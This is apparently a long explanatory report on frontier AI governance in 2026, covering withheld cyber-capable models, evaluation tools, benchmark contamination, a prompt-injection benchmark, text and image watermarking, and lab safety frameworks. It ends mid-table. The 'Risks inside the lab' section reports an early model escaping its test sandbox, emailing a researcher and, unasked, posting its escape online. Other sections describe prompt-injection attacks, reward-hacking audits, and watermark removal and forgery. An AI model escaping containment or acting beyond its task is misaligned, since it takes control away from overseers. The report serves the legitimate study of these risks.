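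But OpenAI also restricted the most dangerous abilities, and Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners at the end of September. A competing model does less damage if its developer is also cautious. Anthropic's warning in May was about someone releasing an equally capable model without strong safeguards. If that happened, defenders would have no more time to prepare, however long Anthropic and OpenAI kept their own restrictions in place.

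### Marketing, scarce computing power and unequal access

Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising. The security expert Bruce Schneier describes Glasswing as "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security. He disputes that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it while withholding the details.

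Anthropic could reply that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, which is why the software industry normally waits until they are fixed. There is also outside evidence of the model's abilities, as the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that such claims create excitement about a new model but thought the caution was probably justified this time. Schneier's criticism is stronger against the claim that Mythos Preview is uniquely good at finding flaws than against the evidence that it can exploit them.

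Understanding AI suggests two other motives. Anthropic was short of computing power, and Mythos Preview cost customers five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. The company may also have wanted to keep competitors from studying its best model. The general release of Fable 5 nine weeks later is evidence against both explanations, but it isn't decisive because Anthropic still limited how much of it subscribers could use. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make Mythos Preview generally available. If so, describing the whole period before Fable 5 as a sacrifice for safety is misleading.

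A separate complaint is about who gets access. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post, objects that every lab now has a model ordinary people can't use. Glasswing's launch partners, mostly large American companies and some of them Anthropic's competitors, got a head start in securing their products. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that countries cut off from the best models have a strong reason to build their own or buy from less cautious suppliers.

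The labs have responded by giving more people access. Glasswing expanded by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. On 6 October Anthropic enlarged its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks on their work. All three levels include Mythos 5.1. OpenAI runs similar schemes, including Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak.

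This answers part of the complaint, since a small security team can now apply for what only selected organisations had in April. The labs still decide who qualifies, and each extra user makes it a little more likely that an attacker gets into an account. Suppose, for illustration, each approved organisation has an independent 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker in. The chance of at least one breach per year is about 5% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 1,000. A lab that keeps widening vetted access therefore also needs to monitor what approved users do.

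### Risks inside the lab

Holding back a public release prevents customers from misusing a model, but it doesn't limit what the model may do while the lab's own staff train, test and use it. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, researchers asked an early version to try to break out of an isolated test environment and send a message to one of them, Sam Bowman. It reached the internet and emailed him. Without being asked, it also posted details of its escape on public websites.

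A long delay can increase these risks because staff keep working with the strongest model while outside researchers, who might notice its faults, can study only weaker ones. Understanding AI raises the possibility that labs will start keeping their best models for internal use, as Anthropic is doing with Model 2.

OpenAI's measures in the summer of 2026 went further than a delayed release because they also covered internal work. The company stopped training runs, cut research systems off from the internet and kept many tasks involving Astra on hold until they met the new security rules. It had learned from the Hugging Face incident, which happened during an internal test, that internal work needed such measures.

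## Publishing evaluation tools

Labs decide whether to release a model largely based on tests they run themselves, and readers of a system card usually have to take the scores on trust. If a lab publishes the test, outsiders can run it on any model they have access to.

Outsiders can repeat a result and look for mistakes in the test if they have the questions and the scoring code. Shared software for running tests makes it easier to compare models under the same conditions. Readers can use transcripts to check whether a model's score is justified.

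Even carefully made tests contain mistakes. BenchCAD is a public test in which models look at pictures of mechanical parts and write code that reproduces them. Anthropic found that the test's instructions mixed up the four camera positions, and that its scoring code rejected some correct shapes because of the coding style of models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The public version now includes both corrections.

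Published transcripts helped Anthropic explain a gap in scores on Toolathlon, a test of office work across many programs. Anthropic's scores for two of its models were about three points higher than those on the public leaderboard. Using the transcripts from Toolathlon's developers, Anthropic traced the gap to 8 runs of one model and 11 of the other, out of 324 each, that had produced no transcript and that the leaderboard had counted as failures.

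Some corrected tests stay private. Experts working for Anthropic corrected 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics test, but Anthropic calls the corrected test an internal version, so others would find it hard to reproduce Anthropic's scores.

### Inspect, Petri and Bloom

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for running tests. An Inspect test has a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a scorer. Because these parts are separate, a researcher can run an old test on a new model by changing little more than the model's name.

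The Decoder reported that Anthropic built Petri, its tool for automated behavioural audits, on Inspect. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, and early trials on 14 leading models revealed deception, among other problems. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK institute made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to stop models noticing that they are in a test. Two months later, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger found in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026) that Petri's audits for reward hacking could pass for real use only 4.6% of the time on average. When they gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the figure rose to 32.8%. The models hacked about as often as before, which is some evidence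 that the artificial scenarios had not badly distorted earlier results, at least for this behaviour.

Petri is now in its third version, which has an add-on called Dish that runs audits inside the software customers use. Anthropic has handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to make Petri independent of any AI lab. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a joint project with the UK institute's red team, offers more than 170 starting scenarios. The handover makes Petri's results more credible, but running it still requires a model to act as judge, and the most capable judges come from the AI labs.

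Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly, while Bloom measures one behaviour that the researcher chooses. Bloom writes new scenarios and estimates how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is. Anthropic released Bloom in December 2025 and has since combined it with Petri. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four behaviours on 16 models. The tool's scores agreed closely with human ratings and reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

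### HealthBench and the length of an answer

OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with more than 48,000 grading criteria written by experts. A grader model checks each answer against the criteria that apply to it. The newer HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations about clinical work, written by doctors. Anthropic now reports results on both tests, so readers can compare the two companies' models.

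| Model | HealthBench | Adjusted for length | HealthBench Professional | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 74.2 | 62.1 |

Fable 5.1 leads on the Professional test until scores are adjusted for answer length, which puts Astra ahead. Long answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost about 3.5 points (1.47 × 1,185/500). Because OpenAI published the formula, anyone can calculate from Fable 5.1's 12.1-point deduction that its answers averaged roughly 6,100 characters.

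The remaining gap of 2.6 points doesn't establish which model is better. Each company tested its own model, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. On DRACO, a public test of research reports, changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of models stays the same. A fair comparison therefore requires labs to share a grader as well as a set of questions.

OpenAI believes the original HealthBench, now more than a year old, is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise. It recommends the Professional version, whose scores have better predicted improvement on OpenAI's private tests.

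### How a public test loses its value

The same publication that allows outsiders to check a test also puts the questions where the next model's training data may come from. This is called contamination. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and would otherwise get a share *a* right, it scores

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*.

A model that can really solve half the problems but has memorised a fifth of them will score 60%.

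*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) measured contamination using MATH-500, a widely used public test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest word for word in more than half of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, did so in under 4%. Qwen's rate fell to zero on problems published after its release. The Qwen model had evidently been trained on much of the test, so its MATH-500 score was poor evidence of how well it could reason.

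Developers can also train towards a test without copying its questions. Li and colleagues did this openly, using AI agents to try training methods and keep those that improved a model's scores on safety benchmarks. Those scores were then weak evidence of safety, so the researchers checked the best methods on a held-back benchmark and with Petri audits. The improvements carried over across ten kinds of misbehaviour. A lab that trained towards every available test would have none left for such a check.

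### Fresh questions, private sets and blocklists

One defence against contamination is to keep writing new questions. Anthropic gives this as one reason for building tools like Bloom, which generates its scenarios. But results from new scenarios are harder to repeat unless researchers also share the settings used to generate the scenarios.

New questions also become less reliable quickly, because models may have trained on them. The research group MathArena takes problems each month from recent mathematics papers. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91% on the 49 problems from June 2026, but its training data extends to the same month. Anthropic hadn't checked for overlap and says it can't rule out some contamination.

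Another defence is to keep some questions private. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey, has over 1,200 public tasks and 120 private ones. Fable 5.1 fully completed 19.1% of the public tasks and 16.7% of the private ones. A lower private score can be a sign of contamination, but this gap is weak evidence of it because the two tests used different software and reasoning settings, and the private score, based on only 120 tasks, has a margin of error of nearly seven points either way. On the individual grading criteria, Fable 5.1 scored higher on the private set, with 93.3% against 90.8%.

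When test questions are private, outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and models are harder to compare. Anthropic did not run private biology tests, such as those from the company LatchBio, on OpenAI's or Google's models. It gives no reason, but testing a competitor's model normally means sending the questions to the competitor's servers.

Blocklists are meant to stop a model from looking up answers during a test. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions, and many websites discuss them. When Anthropic lets a model search the web during this exam, it blocks those sites. Another model then reads the transcripts, and Anthropic marks an answer wrong if it came from a page about the exam. Anthropic publishes the blocklist so other labs can use it. However, the list blocks all of Hugging Face, including legitimate research material, and it can't stop a model from using answers it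 learned in training.

### The Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark

Publishing a safety test can also be dangerous if the test contains working attacks. Gray Swan faced this problem with the indirect prompt injection benchmark it built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, and model developers.

The attacks come from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an early competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

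1. Each scenario gives an agent an ordinary task, such as checking email, and one place where the attacker can insert text.
2. The participant sees the conversation so far and writes an attack meant to cause a particular harmful action.
3. In most scenarios, software checks whether the agent took the action, and a judge model checks whether its final reply hid this from the user.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers usually can't see the conversation, so these rates overstate the risk from a single attempt.

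Gray Swan published the test software but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on a Qwen model and on none of the closed models. Each participating lab got the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the two government institutes got all the attacks. Anyone else can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark. These restrictions keep working attacks away from criminals, but the public attacks are the least useful ones for testing a strong model. None of the benchmark attacks originally collected against that Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5, while those that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time.

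Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter but has held it more often than that. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

The version in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many of the models in the competitions. This puts those models at a disadvantage, since participants revised their attacks until they exploited a weakness in a particular target. An equally robust model that nobody had attacked would have weaknesses too, but the collection would contain few attacks that exploit them.

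The early competition shows how large this effect can be. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model, and about 67 (2.5%) worked on Opus 4.5. Only 44 of the 2,679 had originally beaten Opus 4.5, but at least half of those worked again, making up roughly a third or more of its failures. Without those 44 attacks, its failure rate would have been 1.7% or lower.

For this reason, Anthropic now reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions. Dropping some older models also let it use nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The choice is reasonable, but it removes some of the older models that readers need to judge progress over time. It doesn't eliminate the bias either, because related models can share weaknesses. Apart from attacks developed against Opus 4.5 itself, only those developed against the related Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked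 on it more than 10% of the time. There may also be a bias in the other direction, since a lab that receives the attacks on its old models can use them to train new ones.

OpenAI similarly warns that attackers designed the prompts in its jailbreak tests to beat earlier GPT models, so those models can be expected to score low.

The benchmark has made the labs' claims easier to compare. Early in 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic published attack success rates for different attack surfaces, OpenAI gave only benchmark scores and Google gave only relative improvements. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both reporting results on nearly the same set of attacks, so readers can compare the success rates for 15 attempts, which were 8.5% against OpenAI's Astra and 1.0% against Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The difference in set-up probably doesn't explain Fable 5.1's lead, because OpenAI tested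 Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic switched off its protections specific to prompt injection. Most of Fable 5.1's failures came when it operated a computer through the screen, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use.

### Tests that contain dangerous knowledge

For some tests, even the questions are sensitive. A good test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon asks about the steps where attempts usually fail, and the answer key explains how to get past them. Publishing such a test would help the people it is meant to guard against.

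One solution is to publish a substitute for tests that are too sensitive to release. The WMDP benchmark, released in 2024, has more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on knowledge closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its developers removed sensitive material before publishing it, so any researcher can use it, but multiple-choice questions don't test the practical skills needed to get an experiment to work.

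Alternatively, a lab could show the real test only to vetted people, such as the independent auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose. They argue that many details relevant to safety should stay confidential and that interpreting them takes expertise. They write that developers can currently exert strong influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use such material. A lab could still report the details listed in the STREAM standard without releasing the questions.

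### Measuring safety or general ability

A public test with no contamination or errors can still fail to measure safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined models' results on standard performance tests into a single capability score, then examined how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Several correlated strongly, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. A lab could therefore present a higher score on one of these tests as progress in safety when it had only trained a more capable model.

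Resistance to prompt injection seems to be less closely related to capability. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31, which means that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against one and 4.8% against the other. With only 13 models, though, even a correlation of −0.5 would not have been statistically significant, so a moderate link remains possible. Within the Claude family, more capable models were also more robust.

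HealthBench measures a mixture of capability and safety. A model needs medical knowledge to recognise an emergency, so better knowledge makes its answers safer for patients. But a higher HealthBench score is not evidence that the model will stay within access restrictions or report that it skipped a test.

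## Provenance tools for AI-generated content

Tests and system cards help people judge a model, but they don't help someone tell whether an AI system made an unsigned essay or a photograph of a politician. Developers have three kinds of provenance tool for this.

- Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin that travels with the file. A valid signature proves that a particular company's software issued the record for exactly this file.
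- A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, such as in an image's pixels or a text's choice of words. Finding one makes it likely that a particular company's model produced or processed at least part of the content.
- A classifier guesses from style. Its verdict shows only that the content resembles what AI systems tend to produce.

None of these tools can show that a person made something, because AI-generated content may carry no mark they can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives several reasons this can happen with Claude's output. An older model may have written it before Anthropic added marking, someone may have paraphrased or translated it, the passage may be too short, or a screenshot may have dropped the metadata. A detector for Claude's watermark also can't recognise ChatGPT's, because OpenAI uses a different key and method.

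### Signed metadata and how it gets lost

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include camera makers, news organisations and AI developers. Its signed records are called Content Credentials.

1. The program that creates an image writes a record, which can include the program's name and the time of creation.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one pixel changes, and puts the hash in the record.
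3. It signs the record with a private key. A certificate links the key to the company that made the program.
4. If someone edits the image in another program that supports the standard, that program adds a record of the edits, links it to the earlier record and signs the result.
5. Anyone can then recompute the hash and verify the signatures. If someone has changed the image or the record without signing again, the check fails.

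An attacker needs a trusted company's key to forge a credential, or a way to make the company's software sign something misleading. Removing a credential takes no skill, because it is stored alongside the picture rather than in it. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format as ways credentials get lost. Platforms routinely compress uploads, and the compressed file may not include the original credential.

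A platform could read the record first and show viewers a label, without which the credential achieves little. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its credential intact, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. The test used a single video and took place more than a year ago, so platforms may do better now.

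Even an intact credential doesn't show that a picture is truthful, since a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged scene. Someone could also try to discredit a real photograph by passing it through Claude, which attaches a credential to supported files that it has only processed as well as to those it has made.

### Guessing from style

Of these tools, only classifiers might recognise unmarked AI-generated text, because they don't require the developer's cooperation. Some are trained on examples of human and machine writing, while others use a language model to measure how predictable each word is.

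In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, it would flag 26 of them and 81 of the 900 human ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged essays would be human-written. OpenAI withdrew the classifier six months later because of its low accuracy.

Commercial classifiers such as Pangram may well be much better than this, but they still depend on models writing differently from people, and a user can ask a model to change its style. They can also be unfair to non-native English writers. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) cites evidence that classifiers flag these writers more often, because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. That finding doesn't directly apply to watermark detectors, which look for a key rather than a style.

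### The green-list watermark

The simplest text watermark works by slightly favouring some words over others.

1. Software combines a secret key with the preceding word or words to generate pseudorandom numbers, which look random but which anyone with the key can reproduce. It uses them to put a fraction *g* of the model's vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list.
2. It adds a fixed amount to the model's score for every green word. If green and red words were equally likely, adding 0.62 would raise the chance of a green word from 50% to 65%.
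3. The model picks a word using the adjusted scores, and the software draws up new lists for the next one.

A reader sees ordinary text. A detector with the key can rebuild every list and count the green words. In an unmarked text of *T* words, about *gT* will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(*Tg*(1 − *g*)). The detector computes how many standard deviations the count is above that:

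*z* = (green count − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*)).

If 130 of a text's 200 words are green and *g* is 0.5, *z* is 30/7.07, or 4.24. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

If someone replaces half the words at random, about 65 of the 100 surviving words and about 50 of the 100 new ones will be green. The expected count is then 115, and *z* falls to 2.12. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts needs a *z* of about 2.33, so it would usually miss this one.

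This calculation assumes that the lists stay the same after the edit. If each list depends on the previous word, replacing a word also changes the list for the next word. Only a quarter of the words are then unchanged and preceded by an unchanged word, so the expected count drops to 107.5 and *z* to 1.06. Some schemes avoid this by using one fixed green list, but an attacker can work out a fixed list more easily.

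A passage's length affects its score as much as editing does. If the share of green words stays at 65%, *z* grows with the square root of the number of words, so an unedited passage of 50 words scores only 2.12.

### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

A green list changes the model's probabilities, which slightly but measurably lowers the quality of the text. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, can keep the probabilities unchanged and change only the source of the randomness.

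1. The model computes its probabilities as usual, and the software draws several candidates for the next word. The same word can come up more than once.
2. The key and the last few words give each candidate a pseudorandom number, called a g-value.
3. The candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher g-value advances. The winner of the last round becomes the next word. More rounds make the watermark stronger.
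4. To check a text, the detector recomputes the g-values of its words and averages them. Marked text has a higher average than unmarked text.

In the simplest case, there are two candidates and one round, and the model considers "grey" and "overcast" equally good. Half the time both candidates are the same word, so the key makes no difference. Otherwise the key decides, so if it favours "grey", that word has a 75% chance overall. In other contexts the key favours "overcast", and over many contexts each word still appears half the time. But if the model is 99% sure of a word, the two candidates differ only about 2% of the time. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't affect the choice.

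Google has watermarked Gemini's text with SynthID-Text since 2024 and has released the code publicly. It compared nearly 20 million live Gemini responses with and without the watermark and found no difference in users' ratings. Google ran that comparison itself and published only totals, but Nemecek and colleagues got a similar result using the public code on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Watermarking affected the models' prose no more than changing the random seed did.

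On programming tasks, Gemma answered 61.8% correctly with the watermark and 61.4% without it, while Llama answered 60.7% correctly with it and 63.8% without it, a small but real drop. Repeated answers to the same prompt can also become more alike when the key stays fixed, which a test of single answers wouldn't show.

### OpenAI's withheld watermark

OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. Nemecek and colleagues summarise its reasons. People could remove the mark easily, even a low rate of false positives would mean many wrong accusations at OpenAI's scale, and the burden would fall unevenly on groups such as non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for writing help. OpenAI probably had a commercial reason too. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival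 did not.

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced a new text watermark, textGrain, in response to the EU AI Act. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI would start marking eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere the watermark is off by default, but software developers anywhere can switch it on for some models. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, because OpenAI is still worried about missed watermarks and false positives. The law therefore led OpenAI to introduce the watermark even though its technical objections of 2024 remain.

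The new method deals with a side effect of some earlier schemes, in which the key and the preceding words determine the next word completely. The model then loses the freedom to answer the same question in different ways. textGrain puts a limit on this loss using entropy, a measure of how much choice the model has:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible next word.

In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an interview in a Chinese science newspaper, Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, describes watermarking a choice between two equally likely words, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys is still 50%. With any one key, though, the remaining entropy is about 0.88 bits, so the watermark has used up 0.12 bits, or 12% of the model's freedom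 to choose. The designers set a maximum for that share.

*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) argues that a watermark leaves a weaker signal when it preserves more of the model's freedom to vary its answers. That trade-off is reasonable if varied answers matter more to users than detection does.

### Detection rates, before and after editing

Each of these results uses a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake.

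| Watermark and text | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, prose from Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 59% |
| SynthID-Text, prose from Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 56% |
| textGrain, psychology texts | about 80% | about 95% |

The table doesn't establish that textGrain is twice as good. Nemecek and colleagues used small open models and a basic detector that averages the g-values, although Google's code also includes a trained detector. The textGrain figures are OpenAI's own and cover a subject that allows plenty of freedom in word choice. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gives no figures for that comparison. It also reports substantially lower detection rates for mathematics.

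Watermarks are even harder to detect in program code. Nemecek and colleagues measured how often a marked sample scores higher than an unmarked one, where 50% is chance. The figures were 78% and 82% for prose, but only 55% and 57% for code. Between a quarter and a third of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, and most were short. The evidence suggests that detecting a watermark in code is a bigger problem than the damage it might do, which was the loudest complaint during the public argument over Claude's watermark.

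Even moderate editing can make the signal hard to detect. In 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered textGrain's detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%. The fall is probably so steep because each changed word also disrupts detection at the words after it. If a scheme checks each word using the four before it, changing a quarter of the words leaves only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the positions intact.

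Paraphrasing with a second model also weakens a watermark substantially, and translation generally removes it. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite will erase Claude's watermark, while light editing probably won't. So a student who has Claude's essay rewritten by a model that doesn't watermark its output will probably escape detection. But if a student writes an essay and asks Claude to translate it, the translation will be marked, because Claude chose every word.

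A positive result is more reliable when marked text is common. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens with a detector that catches 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 100 passages are marked, the detector will flag about 80 of them and 9 unmarked ones, so most flags are right. If only 10 are marked, it will flag about 8 of them and 10 unmarked ones. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer passages but miss more marked ones.

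These error rates apply to text that is fully marked or not marked. Much real writing is a mixture, such as a person's draft that Claude has edited, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such text. Google's public detector can at least return "uncertain" instead of yes or no.

### Forgery and hidden tracing

An attacker may also want to add a watermark, for example to make an honest writer look like a cheat or to blame a lab for harmful text. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev queried watermarked models and used the answers to estimate which words the watermark favoured. For less than $50, they could forge or remove several schemes' watermarks, succeeding more than 80% of the time on average. They attacked green-list methods, so that success rate may not hold for SynthID-Text or textGrain. Bengio and colleagues conclude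 more generally that defences lag behind attackers who adapt to them.

Keeping a detector private helps protect a watermark, since anyone who can query the detector freely can keep editing a text until the mark disappears. But a person whose writing is flagged by mistake by Anthropic's or OpenAI's private detector can challenge the result only through that company. Researchers have designed watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a private key can create. These would make forgery harder, though an attacker could still use the public check to confirm that a mark was gone.

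Some users fear that watermarks could identify them. Anthropic says that Claude's watermark carries no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. The published SynthID-Text method doesn't either. But a company could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by trying each key, without adding anything to the text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could distinguish this from a single shared key. An independent audit of the keys could show which approach a company uses, but no accredited body exists to carry one out. Outsiders were able to check a different assurance, that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and their checks supported it.

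### The impossibility argument

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues, gives the most general result against watermarks. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without reducing the content's quality, even if the attacker doesn't know the key or how the watermark works.

1. The attacker starts with a marked answer and makes a small random change, such as rewriting one sentence.
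2. If the new version is at least as good, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise the attacker discards the change and tries another.
3. After enough repetitions, the answer is close to a random choice from all the good answers that such changes can reach.
4. A detector with few false positives must classify nearly all good answers as unmarked, or it would constantly accuse innocent people. The attacker's final answer is therefore almost certainly unmarked too.

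The first assumption is that the attacker can judge the quality of an answer. This is plausible for an essay, since judging one is usually easier than writing it, but less plausible for an expert legal opinion. The second is that a series of small changes can turn the original answer into a wide range of other good answers. A short factual answer may have hardly any good alternatives, but that also leaves little room for a watermark.

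The proof rules out a watermark that nobody can remove, but it doesn't show that removal is always easy. A watermark that deters only people who make no effort to remove it can still be useful. After Anthropic announced its watermark, a removal tool on the code-sharing site GitHub received more than 10,000 stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

Openly downloadable models make watermarks easier to remove. With SynthID-Text and similar methods, the watermark comes from the software that picks each word, not from the model's weights, so anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave that step out. Developers can put identifying patterns into the weights, but these help to identify copies of the model rather than text it wrote. Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. An attacker can also use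 an open model to paraphrase marked text from a closed one, so one capable unmarked model weakens every other developer's watermark.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Adoption has gone furthest for images, video and audio. OpenAI began adding C2PA credentials to images in 2024 and started using Google's SynthID alongside them in May 2026. Using both helps because a watermark may survive when the credential, which can hold more detail, is lost. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the site recognises SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Google says that more than 180 billion pieces of content carry the mark (gen-ai.news, 2026,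 *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*).

A shared detector is a clear improvement on a separate website for each company, but it covers only developers that have adopted SynthID. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) stresses that a clean scan doesn't prove that a person made the file. Meta has instead published its own watermarking tools, including AudioSeal for sound and Video Seal for video, which any developer can use.

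No comparable shared service exists for text. Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026 and applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. By early December it had extended the watermark to older models, including Claude Opus 3. For six of these models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Anthropic offers its detector only as a private preview, mainly to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU, so the same question can produce a watermarked answer in Paris and an unmarked one in New York.

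### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

So much of this happened within a few months because Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect them as AI-generated. Very short text is exempt, and systems on the market before that date have a transition period. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must label deepfakes and certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

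The law doesn't prescribe a particular technique, but companies can follow the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content for practical detail. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The first draft recommended combining several marking techniques on the grounds that no single one was sufficient, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the final version dropped some of the first draft's prescriptions but gave more technical detail.

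The code commits its signatories to providing detection, but Nemecek and colleagues object that it sets no common test that detection has to pass and no shared way to check text from different companies. They want developers to release matched outputs with and without the watermark, disclose their settings and accept independent audits. The first two would take little effort and wouldn't reveal the watermark's key.

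Computer code falls under the same legal duty as prose, yet detection was barely better than chance in the one test described above. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark where an exact output is required and that code generally carries less of it. Outsiders can't tell how much of Claude's code is marked, so they can't tell whether it meets that duty.

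## Voluntary commitments, competition and law

Marking AI-generated content is a legal duty, but most of what labs have promised about more dangerous abilities is voluntary. Labs make these promises in their safety frameworks.

### The parts of a safety framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the usual design. For cyberattacks it works as follows.

1. OpenAI names a danger. It tracks capabilities that could lead to severe harm, by which it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
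2. It sets capability thresholds. A model has High capability if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical is the higher level, which Astra reached.
3. It tests the model. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores on its automated tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Slower studies by experts can follow.
4. It requires safeguards. A High model needs them before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, and OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified what they must be.
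5. Someone decides. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's top leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) have the same basic parts, but the details differ.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
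|---|---|---|---|
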